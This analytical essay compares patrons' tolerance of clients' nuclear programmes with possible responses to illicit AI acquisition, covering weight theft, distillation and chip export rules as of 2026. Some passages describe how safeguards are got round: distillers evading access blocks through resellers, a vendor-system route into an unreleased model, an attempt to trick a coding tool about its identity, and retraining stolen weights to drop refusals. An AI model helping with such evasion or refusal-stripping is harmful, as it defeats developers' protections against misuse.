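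Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that security guarantees may not be enough to stop a client from seeking a bomb. A client in danger can never be certain that its patron will still protect it in twenty years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. The patron must therefore threaten to abandon the client if it keeps pursuing a bomb and promise to keep protecting it if it stops. The threat works when the client depends heavily on the patron's army. Korda (2018) likewise concludes that a patron should combine threats and promises, because either alone tends to make the client hedge by keeping the option of a bomb open.

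In *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka (2018) argues that threatening to abandon a client could make it want the bomb more, if it wants the bomb because it fears abandonment. From archival studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and shorter studies of five other countries, he finds that clients tend to become interested in nuclear weapons when the patron withdraws troops or seems about to. He thinks the patron's best tool for stopping a programme that has already started is the client's need for the patron's trade and technology. His main conclusion is that a patron can deter a programme more easily than it can end one.

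**West Germany.** In the mid-1950s, American news reports suggested that the United States would soon withdraw many troops from Europe. Soon afterwards, West Germany joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. American officials later offered it a part in the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles under joint control, but President Johnson abandoned the plan. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

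Gerzhoy attributes this outcome to American threats and assurances. Lanoszka found that the United States had trouble turning its economic power into agreements with West Germany in the 1960s, and he thinks domestic politics better explains the decision on the treaty. West Germany signed within weeks of Willy Brandt becoming chancellor, which supports his view, but the timing doesn't explain why Brandt had no weapons programme to give up. Jonas Schneider has also challenged this history in an exchange with Gerzhoy, *The United States and West Germany’s Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (2016). American pressure probably helped keep West Germany from getting a bomb, though it is hard to say how much.

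**South Korea.** The evidence for coercion is better here. In 1970 the Nixon administration, having barely consulted the South Korean government, announced that it would withdraw a large part of its forces from the country. South Korea responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials discovered it and put pressure on South Korea from 1974 to 1976. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and then cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. It relied on the United States for much more than troops, including finance for its nuclear power stations.

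Lanoszka calls South Korea an easy target, because its programme was primitive and the United States wanted to show it was serious about proliferation. The success was also incomplete. President Carter then planned to withdraw all American ground troops, and South Korea continued to violate the inspection rules into the early 1980s. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend its nuclear umbrella to South Korea, as it had to Japan, although South Korea was already covered. If people at that level did not know about the guarantee or did not believe in it, it could hardly have reassured them.

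**Taiwan.** The United States stopped Taiwan twice. Taiwan's leaders feared that Washington would abandon them as it improved relations with China, and they began a nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s. In 1976, Taiwan promised under American pressure not to separate plutonium from spent fuel, but it resumed secret work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. Taiwan soon shut down its research reactor at American insistence.

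Taiwan depended on the United States, which had little to lose by coercing it. Stopping Taiwan's nuclear weapons program suited American officials who wanted better relations with China. But rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the United States a reason to hold back from coercing Pakistan.

The table compares these three clients with the two that their patrons failed to stop.

| Client | State of the programme | Patron's main leverage | What the patron risked by pressing |
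|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | No dedicated weapons programme | Troops and a treaty guarantee | Unity of NATO |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Early; no plutonium plant | Troops, reactor finance and technology | Stability on the peninsula |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1987–88 | Research reactor; no bomb material in quantity | Arms and nuclear supplies | Little |
| Pakistan, 1982–89 | Enrichment plant running | Aid, aircraft and missiles | Supply route to the Afghan resistance |
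| North Korea, after 2006 | Bomb already tested | Oil and trade | Collapse of the state |

The three clients that stopped had made less progress toward nuclear weapons, and their patron could press them without endangering a war effort or risking a collapse on its own border. Because these two differences occur together, the five cases do not show which mattered more. Dependence on a patron is by itself a poor predictor of whether a client will stop, since North Korea relied on China at least as heavily as South Korea did on the United States.

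### What else the patron needs

Vipin Narang, a political scientist who later worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, uses the term "sheltered pursuit" in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) for a nuclear weapons programme that a state carries on under the cover of a major power. The patron may dislike the programme, but it shields the client or ignores the programme because it values the client for something else. His examples are Israel and Pakistan, sheltered by the United States, and North Korea, sheltered by China. A sheltered client has a strong reason to hurry, because its patron may soon need it less.

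The client keeps the bomb after the patron's need for its help has passed. Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'*, warn that a decision to shelter an ally's programme is likely to be permanent, since South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons of its own. Pakistan still has its arsenal, although the Soviet army left Afghanistan after about nine years.

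Explaining a patron's inaction by shelter is circular if the inaction is the only evidence of shelter. There must first be independent evidence that the patron needed the client, as there is for Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Clients also don't always plan for shelter. Pakistan began its nuclear programme almost eight years before the invasion gave it any.

Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* (2019) uses foreign threats and domestic politics to explain how American administrations treated the nuclear programmes of vulnerable allies in volatile regions, including Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. An administration tended to accommodate an ally's programme when a rival posed an urgent threat in the region. It had more freedom to coerce the ally when the danger was more distant, but opponents in Congress could then push it towards penalties it did not want.

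Carter's reversal over aid to Pakistan supports Taliaferro's argument. Neither Carter's views nor the enrichment plant had changed, so the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is the obvious cause, although his officials had begun to lower their aims some months earlier. However, the countries Taliaferro studied are all vulnerable allies in dangerous places, so they provide little evidence of how a patron would treat a client it does not much need.

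### The programmes nobody remembers

Pakistan and North Korea are famous cases because they built nuclear weapons. A client that gives up its weapons program early leaves behind some secret cables and perhaps a disused reactor, and few people outside the field hear about it. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often patrons fail or give way.

Lanoszka's table of nuclear programmes from 1945 to 2012 allows a rough correction. It lists weapons programmes in ten states aligned only with the United States. Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs, but Argentina, Australia, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan did not. Not all five stopped because of American pressure. Australia, for example, cancelled its project after the Labor Party came to power. The ten states exclude West Germany and Japan, which appear in the table only for enriching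 uranium or separating plutonium.

Other clients may have wanted a bomb but never started a programme. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for such cases by analysing a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 statistically. He also compiled a data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, after Congress wrote such sanctions into law. But the sanctions that the United States actually imposed mostly failed. According to Matthew Fuhrmann in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Miller's later book counts three successes among 22 programmes already under way, or about 14 percent.

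Both findings can be true if leaders anticipate sanctions. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade, so they drop the idea. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives one success in five, but the threat of sanctions and the sanctions themselves together stopped 16 of the 20.

The argument is weakest on the 15, because nobody can observe whether they wanted a bomb. If ten of them never seriously did, the United States stopped six governments out of ten. To address this, Miller sensibly compares dependent states before and after the threat became credible, but other things changed in the same years. Fuhrmann points out that the NPT came into force in 1970, so close to Miller's dividing line of 1976 that it would be hard to separate their effects statistically. Another reviewer,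 Julia Macdonald, adds that supplier states began jointly restricting nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Lanoszka doubts that other governments learned much from South Korea and Taiwan, because the United States had pressed both quietly.

The same reasoning helps to explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave way to American pressure when many others did not. They had started their programmes before the American threat was credible, and the pressure surprised them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) concludes that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the client depends on the United States and has underestimated the risk of sanctions. By 1982 Pakistan had little reason to be surprised. The United States had already cut off its aid once, and Congress had then waived the law behind the cut-off.

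Miller thinks rewards work less well than sanctions, and Pakistan is one of his examples. Coe objects that Pakistan expected to receive its rewards whether or not it stopped, so the case shows only that unconditional rewards don't produce restraint.

### A simple model of the choice

A short formula makes it easier to compare these explanations. A patron presses its client when

**q × H + R > C**

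- **q** is the chance that pressure works.
- **H** is the harm to the patron if the client succeeds.
- **R** is the outside cost of inaction, such as a fight with the patron's own legislature or penalties from another power.
- **C** is the cost of alienating or destabilising the client.

The formula compares the patron's expected loss from doing nothing with its expected loss from pressing the client. Assume that the client will certainly get the bomb if the patron does nothing. The patron then loses H + R. If it presses, it loses C, and it still suffers the harm H if the pressure fails, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × H + C. Pressing is better when the second loss is smaller, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality above.

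In an invented version of the United States and Pakistan, q is 0.3, H is 10 and R is 1, so the left side is 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4. In 1985, with a war in Afghanistan to supply, C is 8. The patron holds back because pressing would bring an expected loss of 15, against 11 for inaction. By 1990 the Soviet army has left and C has fallen to 2. The patron's objection to the bomb is unchanged, but pressing now brings an expected loss of 9, against 11 for inaction, so it presses.

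The theories disagree partly because they concern different terms. Kroenig mostly explains H, which may be negative for a state that supplies the technology. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the rival's response increases H because one client's bomb leads to others. Gerzhoy and Lanoszka argue about what makes q high. In Taliaferro's account, urgent foreign threats raise C and hostile legislators raise R. Narang's sheltered client builds its bomb while C is high.

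The example keeps q too high by holding it at 0.3 for five years. Early in a programme, a client still needs foreign equipment and has little to show for its money, so it can stop without much embarrassment. Later it has trained engineers, working plants and perhaps a weapon, all of which it keeps if the patron cuts aid. If q had dropped to 0.05 by 1990, the left side would be only 1.5, which is less than 2, so the patron would still hold back even with the war over.

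A rise in R could then make the patron act. The yearly certification required by the Pressler amendment had this effect in 1990. If R rose from 1 to 2, the left side would be 2.5 and the patron would press the client, though with almost no chance of success. This fits a sanction that punished Pakistan for a bomb it already had. China's pressure on North Korea in 2017 also came late, after American threats had made inaction riskier.

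If a patron waits for C to fall, q may therefore fall first. Bas and Coe model a related problem, in which one state has an unclear view of another's nuclear programme and can attack to stop it. In the model, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent. Waiting can make sense for an attack, which doesn't need the other government's agreement. But pressure works only if that government agrees to stop, so a patron that waits for certainty loses the years in which pressure is most likely to work.

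The terms also affect each other. Zia knew how much the Americans needed him, which gave him good reason to doubt their warnings. A high C therefore lowers q, and each warning a patron fails to carry out probably lowers it further. A patron can reduce C by choosing a smaller penalty, such as delaying one aircraft delivery, but a smaller penalty may be less likely to work.

The result can differ for each step towards a bomb. If the patron's only demand in 1985 is that Pakistan not test, C is still 8, and q might be 0.8 because Pakistan gives up little by agreeing. If H is 8, and R is 3 because nobody could hide a test from Congress, the left side is 9.4. This is more than C, so the patron presses. With these numbers, the same government in the same year polices testing and tolerates enrichment, much as the Reagan administration did.

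The model has not yet predicted anything. Anyone who knows that the United States held back in 1985 and acted in 1990 can choose numbers that produce those results, as was done here. The numbers also have no natural unit, so nobody can say how many points a supply route to the Afghan resistance was worth.

To test the model, a researcher would have to estimate each term as at least high or low, using evidence available before the decision, and then check what the patron did. For Pakistan this is partly possible. The State Department's 1984 review and the CIA's 1985 analysis both described very serious harm from cutting off aid, so a forecaster who read them would have set C high and correctly expected restraint. But a forecaster who lowered C as soon as the Soviet troops left would have expected pressure in 1989, a year too early. The fighting around Kabul may have kept C high, but adjusting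 C after the result is known would make the model fit any result.

South Korea may offer a fairer test, because it has no known weapons programme and researchers could write down their estimates now. *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) reports that a large majority of the South Korean public and many conservative politicians support building nuclear weapons. By Lanoszka's reasoning, q should be fairly high, since South Korea still relies on the United States and has not started a weapons programme.

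H is much more disputed than it was in the 1970s. Some American strategists now regard a friendly country's bomb as an acceptable way to reduce the cost of defending it, and Montgomery and Yoshihara write that senior officials have said they are willing to endorse a South Korean one. Montgomery and Yoshihara themselves reject the idea, because a client building a bomb would be a target for its neighbours and would need more American help, at least for some years. Panda and colleagues add that nuclear-armed allies would be harder to influence and could draw the United States into their wars.

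The superpower bargain behind the old policy is also weaker. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the nonproliferation system relied on. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) had already concluded that American nonproliferation policy was becoming less effective. If the United States let South Korea build a bomb, it would most likely be because its leaders had come to think the harm was small. In Pakistan's case, American leaders thought the harm was serious but tolerated the program because they needed Pakistan for a war.

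## Illicit AI acquisition and the responses to it so far

As of early December 2026, neither North Korea nor any other client state is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading AI model. Disputes have mostly been about China. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, and have tightened the rules for chips and data centres in partner countries through which Chinese companies can get round export controls.

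### What there is to take

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips and adjusting the model's weights. Running the finished model takes far less equipment. A state without a strong AI industry could try to steal or imitate a finished model. It could also train its own by buying chips or renting time on someone else's.

| Taken | What the taker gets | What it still lacks | Can the supplier take it back? |
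|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model, to run and alter | Chips to run it on; the data and staff to build its successor | No |
| Abilities, by distillation | Some of the same skills in a model of its own | Chips and engineers for training; the original's full range | No, but it can block further copying |
| Restricted chips | The means to train and run models | A good model, engineers and a large power supply | No, but it can refuse to sell newer ones |
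| Rented computing power | Temporary use of such chips | Control over the machines | Yes |

Stolen weights are worth the most, and a thief would need little equipment to use them. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a powerful American chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. A client could run one copy of the stolen model on that server and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The client would need many more chips to run thousands of copies at once, and the model would fall behind as its owner built better ones.

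American export rules briefly covered model weights by name. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the export classification for weights in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Stealing weights is still a crime under American law, and the government can still restrict a particular model. In June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos.

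Outsiders can also use a model without having its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating how a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model the company had not released to the public. The group got in through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. In such cases the weights stay on the owner's computers, so the owner can cut off access.

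Distillation also starts with access to a stronger model. A company sends that model a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, five billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000, vastly less than creating the stronger model.

Chips are easier to police than files because somebody has to make, ship and install them, and large orders leave a trail, as orders for centrifuge parts did. Renting chips avoids most of that trail. The chips stay abroad and only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the data centre's owner can cut off the customer and has to obey the government of the country where the chips are.

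### North Korea

North Korea is an obvious suspect for a theft of model weights because its state hackers have spied and stolen for years. The AI work that outsiders have found there so far is more modest. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported on Kimsuky, a hacking group that the US Treasury says the North Korean government controls. According to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026), Kimsuky had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running AI models on one's own computers. Genians also found an AI coding tool, speech-to-text software and fake investment reports that AI had apparently written. It concluded that the group was starting to build existing models into its malware and data analysis.

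People mostly use such programs with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so Kimsuky would not have needed to steal those. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, two technology policy specialists, note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that almost all Chinese models are open source. The German technology site heise, in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. A client that can download a model nearly as good as the leading ones has less reason to risk stealing one.

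North Korean hackers can break into companies that have strong reasons to protect themselves. The FBI blames them for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts think the hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is not evidence that they have tried to steal AI model weights. The stolen money could pay for chips or rented computers, if anyone would supply them.

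The lack of a public case is also only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet. American analysts took about two years to discover Pakistan's centrifuge project, which involved a large plant and foreign suppliers. A stolen model on one server would be much harder to find.

### The distillation dispute

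On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

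American developers restrict access from China. According to the advisory, the companies got round this by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of engineers. They also sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

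The detail makes it likely that the agencies had seen company records, but some of the dates conflict. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January but updated both R1 and V3 later in the year, so the agencies may have confused the versions or given the wrong end date. The conflict is a reason for caution about particular entries more than about the whole accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made.

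The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it a few days later, after the American export order, though the government had lifted the order on Fable 5 by mid-July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days to collect the data and use it. That is too short to train a leading model from scratch, but long enough for the last stage of training, when developers refine a model's behaviour with a relatively small number of good examples.

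China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had already cited the short gap in its defence on 27 July, after American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions. It said that the two countries' models were coming out very close together and that some Chinese models were ahead in certain abilities. This argument does not show that Moonshot took no data from Fable 5, but it counts somewhat against the agencies' later claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development, since a company must already be capable to use fresh data so quickly.

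The ministry also claimed in return that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled Chinese models", but did not name any. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes a note describing the statement as China's first direct reply to the accusations about Moonshot. According to the note, the ministry denied any distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Those positions are compatible, but the second makes the denial less convincing.

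Even if the counter-charge is true, the two kinds of copying differ. An American company can usually download a Chinese open-weight model and query it freely, without a false account or reseller. The Chinese companies, according to the US, got around restrictions that the developers had set. But the ministry's claim that the American accusations had no legal basis is not obviously wrong. The advisory's main complaint is that the companies broke the developers' terms of use, which is a weaker charge than theft or smuggling.

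China rejected the September advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited Chinese progress to "self-reliance", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and her ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

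American countermeasures have so far relied heavily on the companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a White House move against distillation in April 2026, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work together against it. The September advisory asks developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that around the end of October the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order reduces DeepSeek's sales but does nothing to stop it from distilling.

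American officials also differ in how seriously they describe the harm from distillation. The agencies called it a threat to American technological leadership. On the day they published, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Texas that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". His argument holds for a company that only imitates, since it will trail whatever it copies. But a company can also combine the copied data with its own research, and spend the months and money it saves on that research.

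### A government and its own companies

The Chinese government could easily punish DeepSeek or Alibaba, which operate under its laws, but it is less clear how much the government knew, so its response is not clearly a case of tolerance. In their phrase about "awareness", the agencies make a hedged claim that the government knew, but they do not accuse it of ordering the campaigns or paying for them. Since September the government has at least had a list of companies and models that it could investigate, and it responded publicly by denying everything and threatening retaliation.

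Even if that is tolerance, it is weak evidence about how China would treat a client. The Chinese government benefits directly when Chinese companies improve, and the companies it is accused of indulging took their data from its main rival. It could stop them without threatening another government or risking the loss of an ally. China would gain much less if North Korea stole an American model, and might have reason to worry about how North Korea would use it. If the stolen model were Chinese, China would be the victim. The closest earlier parallel is China's failure to stop its exporters from supplying Pakistan, but in that case the goods went to a client.

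China may be more willing to act when the technology at risk is its own. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The proposals covered both closed and open models, according to Fortune (2026), and the meetings also dealt with restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. One Reuters source said officials had discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology.

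That last detail comes from a single source, and the meetings were about proposals. If China adopted them, it would be treating some AI models as technology that foreigners should not have. Its police would have a legal reason to pursue people who leaked a Chinese model to North Korea, but not people who gave North Korea an American one, unless the law also covered foreign companies' secrets. Restrictions on open models would also leave clients with less to download freely, which might make theft more attractive.

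### Chips through partner countries

The American government has faced a different problem with its own partners. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere if the buyer is a company headquartered in China or a subsidiary of one. In 2026 it had to clarify that this requirement was still in force. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had acquired high-end processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without the required licences.

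American policy had helped to create the doubt. The January 2025 rule that covered weights had also set up worldwide licensing for chips. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) clarified that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, but allowed genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules to carry on.

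Renting chips remotely did not violate American export controls. BIS had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foreign data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could legally ship to China without a licence. For most of this period, the United States was leaving a gap in its law open rather than declining to enforce the law.

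A new rule narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China and North Korea. The licence requirement also applies if somebody later resells the chips or changes their use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

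The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To score a chip, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H200s. That many chips could run 95 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, but would be far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that want to train their own models, and it would do little against a client that had stolen a model and needed only a few servers to run it.

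BIS also gave diversion as its reason for requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempted many sales to American-owned companies there. All five countries have useful relations with the United States, and Thailand is a treaty ally, so this is some evidence that the American government will inconvenience its partners to keep chips from China. It regulated exporters and data centres rather than withholding aid or arms from the partners' governments. American officials used the same method against Pakistan's purchases in the 1980s.

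These countries are also poor stand-ins for Pakistan. They are transit points for chips that Chinese companies want, as Dubai was for Khan's network. A partner government that cooperates with the United States loses some business, but it does not have to give up a weapon it regards as vital to its survival.

The United States lets China buy some advanced chips. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of sales to China for chips below set limits on performance and memory speed. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American policy therefore serves both security and commercial aims. BIS says it wants other countries to adopt American technology, which gives it a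 reason not to make licences too hard for partners to get.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China began discussing AI risks again in 2026. Their talks in Geneva two years earlier had gone badly, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the turning point came in April, when Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May.

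After that summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Read literally, this covers criminals and terrorists but not Kimsuky, which the North Korean government controls, or any other client's army or intelligence service.

The omission may not have been deliberate, since Bessent used the phrase in a television interview, not in an agreed text. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the plan on 19 May as an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Nonstate actors are an easy place for officials to start, because both governments can oppose terrorists without criticising anyone's ally. Three American senators whom Semafor asked about the plan did not mention client states either. Richard Blumenthal, the most critical of them, worried that talks would lead to China itself stealing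 intellectual property.

Some analysts wanted a wider agenda. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, thought the governments could agree on red lines for "model theft" and use by third parties, among other dangers. His proposal might have covered North Korea, since a third party could be a state. MacCarthy and Schonander reject it as too ambitious, and recommend that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. Their plan would be easier to agree on, but it would not commit either government to act against a client.

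At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' descriptions, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both describe the dialogue as being about "risks and benefits" and mention incidents without defining them. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If Chinese intelligence learned that North Korea had copied an American model, China could report it through the channel, but the published wording would not oblige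 it to.

The next meeting was in Shenzhen in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. The agreement extends a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It limits how the American and Chinese armed forces may use their own AI, but does not deal with a client that acquires somebody else's.

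## The argument from nuclear precedent to AI, premise by premise

Nobody has publicly caught a client state stealing a leading AI model, so any forecast of how its patron would react has to rely on comparison. The comparison with nuclear weapons has five premises:

1. Patrons usually knew enough about a client's illicit programme to act.
2. They had leverage over the client.
3. They held back when the client served a more urgent aim.
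4. They acted when their own costs rose.
5. Illicit AI acquisition would put a patron in a similar position.

If all five premises are true, a patron that discovers a client's AI theft will probably tolerate the theft while it needs the client, and act once inaction starts to harm its own interests. The first four premises are claims about history, and the forecast could be wrong even if they are all true, because AI may differ from nuclear technology in ways that change the patron's choice.

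### The four claims about history

The claim that patrons knew enough can be criticised as hindsight. Historians can pick the correct warnings out of records that also contained wrong ones, and American analysts spent years expecting a Pakistani plutonium bomb while Khan was building centrifuges. But the Americans found the Kahuta plant several years before they thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb, so they had time to act. China has had strong evidence of North Korea's bomb since the first test in 2006. The criticism is stronger for Khan's first sales to Iran, which Western agencies missed. Patrons have known more about their clients' own programmes than about what their clients passed on, and files are much easier to pass on than centrifuges.

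A sceptic can accept that patrons had money and arms to withhold but deny that this gave them leverage, because withholding them would not have changed the client's mind. North Korea closed its own border in 2020, lost most of its trade and went on developing missiles. The argument, however, requires only that the patron could have made the programme more expensive for the client. The United States could have done this by withholding aid from Pakistan, and China did it for North Korea's programme in 2017. But the less that pressure could have achieved, the harder it is to distinguish tolerance from a reasonable judgement that pressure would fail.

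The third premise has the same problem. Carter's officials had largely given up on stopping Pakistan's enrichment by June 1979, six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made them need Pakistan. Perhaps American officials later held back because they thought the effort was hopeless, and the war only gave them a better excuse. Documents from the 1980s count against this, because officials repeatedly cited Afghanistan when they argued against penalties. Hopelessness also doesn't explain the $3.2 billion aid package, though it might explain why the United States stopped threatening Pakistan.

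The premise needs rewording to cover China, which mainly feared that North Korea would collapse. The broader version is that a patron holds back when pressure would endanger something it values more than nonproliferation, whether the client's help or the client's survival.

The evidence for the fourth premise is thinner. The premise fits 1990, when the Pressler amendment forced a decision on President Bush, and 2017, when China faced a possible war on its border and American sanctions on its banks. It fits October 2003 poorly, because American officials had the *BBC China* stopped when they badly needed Pakistan. They did limit the harm to American interests by acting against the ship and its suppliers and sparing Pakistan's government. But if a patron may act either because inaction would now harm it more or because action would now harm it less, the premise can explain almost anything afterwards,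 so a forecaster has to specify in advance which harms count.

### How a stolen model differs from a bomb programme

Pakistan took most of a decade to get from Khan's first laboratory to a bomb, and its patrons could have intervened in any of those years. A thief could copy an AI model in an afternoon. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example fills 1,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 gigabits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the owner limited the connection to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days.

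Nevo, Lahav and colleagues recommend physical limits of this kind in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. They identified about 38 ways to attack a developer's security and judged that roughly a dozen were probably feasible only for states. At the time, they thought no developer could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary defences might take five years to build. They also mention at least one earlier irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its day.

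After Libya gave up its nuclear programme, inspectors could see that the equipment had left the country. But a client that returned a stolen model could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. A demand to undo the theft would therefore almost certainly fail. The patron could instead demand that the client not attack anyone with the model or share it, much as Reagan told Zia not to test a bomb or transfer the technology. But other governments can detect a nuclear test, while a client could use a model or send it to a third country without anyone noticing.

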